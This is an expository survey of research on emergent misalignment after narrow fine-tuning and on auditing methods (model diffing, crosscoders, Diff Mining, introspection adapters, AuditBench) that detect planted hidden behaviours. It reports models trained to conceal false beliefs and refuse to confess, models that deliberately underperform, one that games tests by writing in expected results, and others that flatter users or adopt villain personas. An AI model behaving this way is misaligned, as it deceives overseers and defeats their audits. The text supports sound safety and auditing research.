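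Later experiments made the effect easier to study. Many of the early models' answers were incoherent, but *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports raising the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99% with new datasets, and producing the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained controls on good advice in the same fields. On eight open-ended questions, the models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers between 16.7% and 35.0% of the time, while no control did so more than 0.42% of the time.

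Training examples need not be harmful to cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became misaligned to some degree. Fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that some examples within a harmful dataset contribute much more to misalignment than others.

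Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They compared average feature activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and steered the model with each one. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

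They suggest that pretraining on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, including the rest of their behaviour. The steering results support this account because they involve interventions as well as correlations. Vetter and colleagues obtained similar results in their four models, while randomly chosen features that had shifted almost never caused coherent misalignment. Still, only a fifth of the features they had selected as plausible causes worked, and how much a feature had shifted did not predict how well it steered.

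*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that erosion isn't the whole explanation. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had little safety training to erode, because it had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Under reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, so safety training may limit the spread of misalignment in some settings.

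### Is the wide disposition the shorter description?

The two-part code suggests a more general explanation. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the relevant length is that of the change, not of the whole model. On this argument, fine-tuning tends to find small changes that greatly reduce the loss, and strengthening a character the model can already imitate is such a change. Confining the character to computer code would take a further change, which would not reduce the loss at all because the training data contain only code. Fine-tuning should therefore produce the character without the restriction.

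Soligo and colleagues examined whether fine-tuning favours the smaller change. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), their study found that general misalignment was much easier to reach than narrow misalignment on measures of efficiency and stability. Paulo and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues could produce narrow misalignment by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The model can therefore learn narrow misalignment, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

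Zhang and colleagues then tried to reach a narrow solution without a penalty by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* covers 29 such schedules, and none matched or lowered the training loss while clearly improving behaviour elsewhere. This fits the argument, but the test used one model and one dataset of risky financial advice, and changing the schedule is a fairly mild intervention.

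Steering provides good support for the claim that the character already exists in the starting model, because it can bring the character out without any fine-tuning. But training on text about villains is apparently not enough to bring it out reliably. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The examples may have to show the assistant itself answering as a villain, or something in the phrasing of machine-written text may matter.

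The remaining premise is that nothing in the data favours learning the restriction. If so, adding ordinary conversations should favour it, because a misaligned character would predict them badly. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful chat responses and found that it did. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so the restriction the model had learned depended more on how the training data looked than on its subject.

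In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

The argument is therefore reasonably consistent with these tests, but its use of the word "shorter" is a weakness. A change is short or long only relative to what the starting model already represents, and none of these experiments measures its length in bits. Without an independent measure, such as the efficiency tests of Soligo and colleagues, one could call whatever solution training finds the short one, and no result could refute the argument. The argument also doesn't explain why *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the effect in so few models. A wide disposition also varies in strength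 from one question to another. Zhang and colleagues used the activations that different questions produced before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well a fine-tuned model behaved on those questions.

### Giving the flawed examples an explanation

If a model becomes misaligned because a bad character is the simplest explanation of its training examples, then providing a simpler explanation should prevent the change. The control in which users asked for insecure code had already given some evidence for this. Tan and colleagues used the idea in a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the training examples before fine-tuning, and remove the instruction afterwards.

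The simplest test used maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking prompt that described a model writing code, without mentioning errors, had no protective effect. The instruction therefore has to account for the behaviour, but it does not have to give a benign reason.

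Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. In the two-response model above, the upward pull of a training example that shows A is 1 minus the probability the model already gives A. If an instruction raises that probability from 1% to 50%, the pull falls from 0.99 to 0.5, and there is less pressure to change how the model behaves in general. To test this, they first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

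Inoculation is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the erosion account. If the flawed code alone eroded the model's safety training, adding the instruction should make little difference, because the model trains on the same code either way.

But the broad disposition may persist under narrower conditions. Dubiński and colleagues retested the control with legitimate requests on GPT-4.1. The trained models looked normal on the standard questions, but when they added wording that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect. Tan and colleagues likewise found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model they had inoculated.

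Inoculation can also weaken wanted traits. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the learned habit of writing in capitals. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make both good and bad traits depend on features of the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a temporary adapter trained to show the unwanted trait. The basic version suppresses that trait strongly but preserves less of the wanted trait than an inoculation prompt does.

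The most extreme result in *Conditional misalignment* comes from a dataset that mixed 90 answers fitting Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts that used the 90 answers' distinctive format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the instruction was absent from the prompt, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time in the same format. When it was restored, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though it varied widely between training runs.

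## Finding what changed by comparing two versions of a model

Model diffing means comparing a model before and after training to look for what changed. Without the starting model, an investigator has to guess which prompts will bring out the trained model's new behaviors. The method resembles code review, where programmers check a new version of a program by reading only the lines that changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of model diffing to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

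A comparison can show that a change is present, where in the model it is, or that it causes a particular behaviour. Two models may compute different activations on every sentence and still produce the same text, because later layers do not use the difference. To show that a difference causes a behaviour, an investigator has to intervene, for example by adding the difference to one model or removing it from the other, and then check whether the behaviour changes.

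### Why the weight difference is unreadable

A changed weight, unlike most changed lines of code, can't be interpreted by itself. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and training raises w₁ from 1 to 2. The output doubles if w₂ is 1 but doesn't change if w₂ is 0. Different weight changes can also have the same effect. If both weights start at 1, raising either one to 2 doubles the output. In a language model, the effect of each weight depends on the input and on billions of other weights.

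Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start from the premise that weight differences are not generally interpretable, and train an adapter that makes the model describe how it changed. The differences do have some structure. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices, ordered by size, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that keeping only the largest of these in each weight-difference matrix isolates planted behaviours. The change is therefore concentrated in a few directions, but someone still has to run the reduced model to identify the behaviour.

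### Activation differences on unrelated text

Activations are easier to interpret than weights, because researchers already have ways of turning them into words. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a starting model and a trained model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they took the activations of the middle layer and computed

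average difference = mean over all samples of (trained activation − starting activation)

Averaging the difference in activations between the two versions over many texts cancels most of what depends on the particular text. This leaves a constant shift that training added to the activations regardless of the text.

The researchers used a tool called Patchscope to translate the average activation difference into words. They wrote a prompt in which each line repeats a word, put a placeholder on the last line, and replaced the placeholder's activation with a scaled copy of the difference. The model then predicts a next token that fits the difference. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the likeliest tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning across the test models.

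They also steered the trained model with a multiple of the difference to exaggerate its effect. They asked one model, trained on risky financial advice, for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With steering, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling one's returns.

The study covered 33 test models with planted changes, built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice about baking cakes. Six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

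To measure how useful the traces were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models five times. It identified the broad objective of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. For specific details, the rates were 30% with the traces and about 1% without them. The researchers count this as an improvement of over 30 times, but that ratio is less informative than it looks because the rate without traces is close to zero. A more telling result is that the agent with traces still identified 82% of the objectives when it couldn't ask any questions.

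The traces were so clear that the researchers suspected overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the trained model's activations along the average difference with the starting model's, leaving other directions unchanged. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested, so the constant shift had helped predict them. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three, which suggests that the shift hurt predictions on other text. In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction was disruptive, so the test was inconclusive.

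Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data reduces the pressure on a model to represent the fine-tuning topic, such as cakes, in every context. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the grade for identifying the broad objective. In one small Llama model, the traces fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Learning declined less in the other two models, so a planted change can persist after its most readable trace has largely gone.

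### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

An average over unrelated text can miss a change that appears only on certain inputs. A crosscoder looks for such changes by extending the sparse autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, to two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it as preliminary work. Both models share one list of features, and for a given input each feature has a single strength fᵢ, which is zero for most features. Each feature also has two vectors, sᵢ for the starting model and tᵢ for the trained one. If a and b are the two models' activations, the crosscoder approximates them by

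a′ = Σ fᵢ sᵢ + constant

b′ = Σ fᵢ tᵢ + constant

and trains to minimise

loss = |a − a′|² + |b − b′|² + λ Σ fᵢ (|sᵢ| + |tᵢ|)

The first two terms penalise reconstruction errors. The last penalises using many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the trained model, its vector sᵢ should shrink to zero. Researchers can therefore look for new features by comparing the lengths of each feature's two vectors.

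Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those exclusive to Sonnet, and those exclusive to the base model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive features tend to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things.

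Many of these features may not have been new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which came before the paper on activation differences, identified two ways the loss can make an old feature look new.

One is shrinkage. Suppose each model's activation is a single number, and a feature with strength 1 contributes 0.2 in the starting model and 1 in the trained model. With λ = 0.5, the value of s that minimises (0.2 − s)² + 0.5s is 0. The same calculation for the trained model gives t = 0.75. The feature already contributed a fifth as much in the starting model as in the trained one, but the crosscoder makes it look as if training created it.

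The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a separate feature for each model. If both vectors have length 1, a shared feature adds f(1 + 1) to the penalty, and two separate features add f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1). These totals are equal, so the loss does not favor the correct description.

Latent scaling is a check for both problems. It takes a supposedly new feature and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the activations of each model:

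β = the value that minimises Σ |β f t − activation|², summed over many inputs

The ratio of the starting model's β to the trained model's should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one that both models use equally. In the shrinkage example, the two values are 0.2/0.75 and 1/0.75, so the ratio is 0.2, which shows that the feature was already present in the starting model. Repeating the fit on the crosscoder's errors detects shrinkage, because the errors contain the missing contribution. Repeating it on the reconstruction detects decoupling, because other features have already accounted for the concept.

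Minder and colleagues applied the check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The original kind of crosscoder gave 3,176 apparently chat-only features, most of which had one or both problems. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length. It keeps only the most active features, about 100 per input, so storing a concept twice wastes one of those places. Its chat-only features passed the check far more often and were easier to interpret. Some responded to false information or personal questions, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. The features also helped close the gap between the two models' predictions, which is evidence that they play a causal role.

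A limited number of places creates a new difficulty when the change is small. Features that both models use improve both reconstructions, so they crowd out a rare feature that matters only after a narrow fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared, and add a term to the loss:

delta loss = |(b − a) − Σ fᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ)|², summed over the non-shared features only

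The shared features cannot reduce this term, so the other features have to account for the difference between the models. To make the difference larger, the researchers also collect both models' answers to general prompts and run each answer through both models.

They tried the method on ten test models of the same four kinds as in the activation-difference study. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features for which the trained-model vector made up the largest share of the two vectors' combined length. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the behaviour and the inputs that activated it fitted the planted change. The new method succeeded on all ten models, and older crosscoders succeeded on four to six. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, the trained-model vector's share was between 49% and 51% for every non-shared feature, and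 no feature passed the tests. So the extra loss term does not seem to create false differences. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data where it was available. An outside investigator may not have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, one starting model correctly disagreed, but it endorsed the claim when steered with the feature. This shows that adding the feature is enough to produce the false answer, but not that the starting model already held the false belief in some hidden form, since the added vector may itself carry the information. For emergent misalignment, adding the relevant feature to the starting model had a stronger effect than subtracting it from the trained model, so the feature probably isn't the only thing maintaining the behaviour.

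It is also unclear how much a crosscoder improves on the simple average difference. The average difference did about as well at describing the false-fact and misaligned models, equally well on the secret-word game, and better on the love of cats. However, its scores were the best published ones and came from an agent that could ask questions, while the crosscoder's came from a grader that saw only fixed outputs. A crosscoder also provides separate features that an investigator can test one at a time, which the average difference does not.

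### Comparing output probabilities

Diff Mining needs neither activations nor weights. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For each token v after a context x,

difference(v, x) = trained logit(v, x) − starting logit(v, x)

The suggested method uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At every position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists. The most frequent tokens summarize the change.

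Comparing the two versions' logits can reveal changes that wouldn't show up in samples of the model's writing. If training raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the word will still hardly ever appear, but its logit will have risen by about 4.6. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a related method that amplifies the logit difference while the model writes, so that rare behaviours become common enough to see. Kocher and colleagues point out that the amplification needed to bring out a very unlikely token may make the text incoherent. Counting tokens on fixed text avoids this problem.

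Diff Mining gave more relevant tokens than the average activation difference did, even under the kind of dilution that had hidden the activation traces. This held at every mixture tested, from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, and agents that received the Diff Mining tokens scored higher. So dilution removes less of the evidence than the activation results alone suggested.

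A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score better with chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. A single pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. These tokens are a useful start for an audit, but an investigator can't tell from "chocolate" alone whether the model adds it or avoids it. The researchers testing Diff Mining also had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them.

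The differences a comparison reveals also depend on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief that reward models favour such words in Spanish answers. Mathematics problems revealed a habit of writing probabilities as odds. An investigator who tried only English web pages would have missed both. This is true of the other comparisons too, because a difference that depends on a condition shows up only if some of the text meets that condition.

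Kocher and colleagues also grouped the tokens that rose together in a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words, another mostly coding words, and a third almost entirely fragments in capital letters. The capitals came from the headings of the synthetic documents and were a real but unintended effect of training.

### Locating a behaviour in the weight difference

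An investigator who already has a behaviour in mind can ask which of the weight changes produce it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do this by applying the weight difference in part:

new weights = starting weights + mask × (trained weights − starting weights)

The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each row of each weight matrix. At 0 a row keeps its starting weights, and at 1 it gets its trained weights. The method leaves both sets of weights alone and trains a score for every row. At each step it draws a random budget k and sets

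maskᵢ = σ(scoreᵢ + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is the constant that makes the mask values add up to k. It then runs the partly changed model and adjusts the scores to improve its performance on the target. Because k varies, the result is a ranking of all the rows and not a single selection. A larger budget raises every mask value, so the rows chosen for a small budget stay in the selection for a larger one, like nested Russian dolls.

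The researchers used this to study behaviors that spread beyond the training data. They fine-tuned models on bad medical or financial advice, and on behaviors that a program can check, such as answering French questions in German. They ranked the rows by how much each lowered the training loss, then tested the partly changed models on prompts like the training data and on prompts outside it.

The top 0.1% of the weight difference gave nearly all the improvement in loss on unseen examples from the same task. It gave less of the improvement on the training examples, presumably because some of that improvement came from memorisation. Less than 1% of the difference was enough to reproduce the trained behaviour on familiar kinds of prompt, but reproducing its spread to other prompts usually took more. For some datasets, keeping a very small part of the difference preserved the narrow behaviour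 and almost eliminated the spread. For others, the narrow behaviour and the spread rose together, as when Qwen 2.5 14B was trained on bad medical advice.

These results complicate the argument that a wide disposition is the shorter description. In some models, a small part of the weight difference contains a narrow solution, even though training produced a wide one. But both findings can be true, because the number of rows a behaviour needs doesn't measure how easily gradient descent reaches it.

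Locating a behaviour can also mean finding changes that are sufficient for it or changes that are necessary for it. If adding 0.1% of the changes to the starting model produces the behaviour, those changes are sufficient, though the other 99.9% might be too. To test whether changes are necessary, the investigator sets them back to their starting values in the trained model. Arora and colleagues did this for refusals of harmful requests in two Llama chat models. Restoring between 1% and 2% of the weights removed most refusals and left other abilities largely intact. Both tests intervene on the model, so they establish a causal role as well as a location. But the investigator has to name the behaviour first, and the ranking for the spreading habits also required the fine-tuning data.

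### How realistic are planted changes?

Researchers can score a method on test models because someone knows the right answer. Minder, Slocum and colleagues raise the objection, against their own results, that the changes in such models are too easy to find. When they applied activation differences to ordinary chat training, they found minimal traces or none. Fine-tuning on a realistic but limited domain left traces that were weaker than those in the test models but still partly detectable.

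In a further experiment, the researchers compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts. Agents identified the facts about as well as before. The narrow final stage of training had affected the averages more strongly than the much broader chat training before it.

They advise mixing as much unrelated data into the fine-tuning as possible without losing the planted change. This makes the models harder test cases, but it may also confine the planted behaviour to prompts that resemble the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found with insecure code. A comparison on random web text could then fail because the behaviour had become conditional, not because its trace was faint. Anyone building such a model needs to check which prompts still produce the planted behaviour before counting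 a missed detection against a method.

Planted changes can also be hard to find. Kocher and colleagues describe an auditing game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

The results on planted changes should carry over fairly well to fine-tuning on a single topic, which companies also do for commercial reasons. Broad training has been tested less, and in different ways. The refusal experiment succeeded on real chat models, but the researchers had chosen the behaviour in advance. With crosscoders, researchers can look for changes without choosing a behaviour first, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) extends the method to a series of checkpoints to follow features as they form during pretraining. Among the changes from Gemma's chat training, Minder and colleagues found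 features for several kinds of refusal and could check their effects. There is no complete list of what that training changed, so the share they found is unknown.

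## Asking the model how it was changed

Model diffing produces tokens, features or ranked weights that someone has to interpret. Several research groups have instead tried to make the trained model describe in words how training changed it.

Such a description could cover what the model now does, how that differs from what the starting model did, or what in training caused the difference. In the toy model with one weight, the three reports would be "the output is 6", "the output rose from 0 to 6" and "the training numbers were 2, 4, 6 and 12". The final weight is enough to check the first report, and checking the second also requires the starting weight. Both weights together are not enough to confirm the third, because training on 5, 5, 7 and 7 would have produced the same change. Researchers have had uneven success with reports of current behaviour and of differences, and almost none with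 reports of causes.

### Training an adapter to describe changes

Asking a fine-tuned model directly how it was changed rarely works. Goel and colleagues therefore developed Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter that gets the model to answer. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure on a larger scale.

The researchers fine-tune many copies of one starting model, each to show a different known behaviour. For each copy they write a question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and the correct answer. They then freeze the copies and train one further adapter, A, which they attach to each copy in turn. If W₀ stands for the starting weights and Δᵢ for the weight difference of copy i, the adapter minimises

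loss(A) = average over all copies of −log P(answerᵢ | questionᵢ), computed with weights W₀ + Δᵢ + A

This is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, except that the model changes from example to example. When every copy gets the same question, the adapter can lower the loss somewhat by learning which answers are common, but to lower it further, it must make the answer depend on Δᵢ. After training, an investigator attaches the adapter to a model with an unknown change and asks the same question.

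Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small weight differences, each of which caused a model to keep mentioning a certain topic, such as American professional basketball, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave answers that averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without it. A second adapter learned to recover the headline behind 100 invented news stories and scored 4.22. Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models.

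To overcome this narrowness, Shenoy and colleagues used larger models and almost 700 planted behaviours in eight categories, including harmful role-play, habits tied to a trigger and habits that appear only rarely. To discourage false reports, they also had the adapter describe models it had not trained on and a second language model grade the descriptions. A round of DPO then trained the adapter to prefer the accurate ones. Model size made the most difference. Without the DPO round, the rate of correct reports on held-out models in the Qwen3 family rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

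A planted behaviour is both something the model now does and a difference from the starting model, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the adapter has learned to report. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two hidden behaviours. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, it reported them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviours were already in the model from which they made all the copies, the rates were 8% and 10%. The adapter therefore seems to respond mainly, but not only, to differences.

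### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a standard test for methods of finding hidden behaviours. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gives four versions of the model for each behaviour.

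An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with a model and may also use a tool. It then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool.

Tools that produce good evidence when tested on their own often help the agent much less. Sometimes the agent doesn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, it never did. Other tools distract the agent, such as a steering method that led models to admit to faults they didn't have. The agent may also fail to draw a conclusion from good evidence. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

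Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter. The next-best method reached 53%, and the best method that used the model's internals reached 44%. In the revised version of *AuditBench*, however, the agent reached 58.0% when a helper model wrote many text openings for the audited model to continue, and 35.5% with chat alone. The adapter therefore seems about equal to the best tool that uses only prompts and outputs.

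The scoring is also lenient on false reports, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter described the planted behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models, which shows wide coverage but is little evidence of how far to trust a single report.

### Side effects that nobody planted

Developers usually want to know about changes they did not intend. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies 213 publicly available fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, which their makers had trained for many different purposes. The researchers gave the models 1,523 harmful or risky requests in 13 categories, such as fraud, malware and privacy violations, and a language model scored how far each response complied, from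 1 to 5. For each category, they subtracted the starting model's average score from the fine-tuned model's, and the adapter had to report whether the fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither.

They also changed the adapter's design. For a layer with input x, an ordinary introspection adapter gives

output = W₀x + Δx + A(x)

so it cannot examine the fine-tuning's contribution, Δx, separately at that layer. Their delta-aware adapter receives the two contributions as separate inputs:

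output = W₀x + A(W₀x, Δx)

Here the fine-tuning affects the layer's output only through the adapter, so the system that answers is a reader built around the trained model, not quite the trained model itself.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the direction of change, first for Qwen and then for Gemma. "New" means the adapter's training did not include those models or categories.

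| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 64.6 / 53.7 | 43.7 / 45.0 | 48.4 / 51.0 |
| Asking without an adapter | 12.9 / 29.4 | 26.7 / 23.2 | 22.3 / 31.8 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 66.4 / 50.9 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 45.0 / 47.1 |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6 / 52.7 | 62.1 / 60.9 | 47.0 / 43.6 |
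| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6 / 60.6 | 66.9 / 61.2 | 56.3 / 51.9 |

When both the model and the category were new, the delta-aware adapter beat the fixed answer by eight points on Qwen but by less than one on Gemma. On a measure that weights rare and common answers equally, it scored 26.3 on Gemma, below the 31.3 for random guessing, so it probably gave the most common answer most of the time. A plain classifier trained on the same model's activations was competitive throughout. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for self-reports.

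Some of the errors may come from the labels. Any average change of 0.08 points or more counted as safer or riskier, and the new category on political persuasion had only 20 prompts. A single response moving from 1 to 3 would raise that category's average by 0.1 and change the correct answer to "riskier".

An adapter can also describe a change in more detail than a classifier can. In free-form reports, both kinds of adapter outperformed the unaided model in every setting, and the delta-aware version did best.

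### False reports

An adapter tends to report a false behaviour when it detects none. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports, especially when they attached the adapter to the starting model. Many of the behaviours it described there came from the adapter's own training set.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the published Qwen adapter on eight fine-tuned models, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right. The hit rate ranged from 100% for a model that inserted French phrases into its answers to zero for one that switched entirely to French. For the inserted-phrase behaviour, changing only the original fine-tuning settings took the hit rate from nearly perfect to almost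 nothing. Across all eight models, 59% of the responses confidently described a wrong behaviour. For the two models where the adapter found essentially nothing, the figure was at least 99%. An investigator therefore can't tell from the adapter's confidence whether it has detected anything.

Their alternative trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It raised the average hit rate from 39% to 66% and roughly halved the false reports, to 29%. But it requires that data, which outsiders rarely have.

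Another remedy is to teach the system to abstain. Chen, Lin and Shao (*Imprint Reader*, 2026) retrained a whole model to describe weight differences attached to it. In a quarter of the training cases, the difference was either zero or random noise, and the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. On new weight differences, the system produced a correct description within 100 attempts for 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts. These rates are probably low partly because the questions gave no hint of the subject. An investigator would also have to work out which of the 100 attempts was correct.

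### Telling insight from plausible guessing

A model's correct report about itself may come from information inside the model or from a good guess. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two requirements for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain, and it must come from a representation of those states, not from their ordinary effect on the output. They re-examined tests in which models had seemed to report their own activations. In some, simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. In another, four open models were supposed to detect interference with their activations (steering), but they often mistook an unusual prompt for it.

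Introspection adapters have an advantage on the first requirement. If two models get the same question and the same adapter, any systematic difference between their answers must come from their weights. But an adapter could still score well by always naming a common kind of misbehaviour, so researchers need to check that the answer depends on how the particular model was changed. Chen and colleagues did this by swapping weight differences between examples. With the matching difference, the correct description scored 0.1255 natural-log units per token higher than with another difference of the same type, which makes each token about 13% more likely on average. The system was therefore using some information from the weights, though not much.

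Kutsyk and Zieliński tested their own adapter at five checkpoints of the model that learned to switch to French. Its hit rate was at most 8% at the two early checkpoints, before the model had properly learned the behaviour, and above 50% at the three later ones. The adapter had access to the same training data each time, so if it were only summarising that data, it should have succeeded from the start.

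The second requirement is harder to meet. A model trained to mention basketball may answer "basketball" to a question about its topic only because training made that word more likely, without representing anything about itself. This hardly matters to an auditor who only needs a lead, but it matters more to someone who wants to rely on reports about kinds of change that the adapter has never seen.

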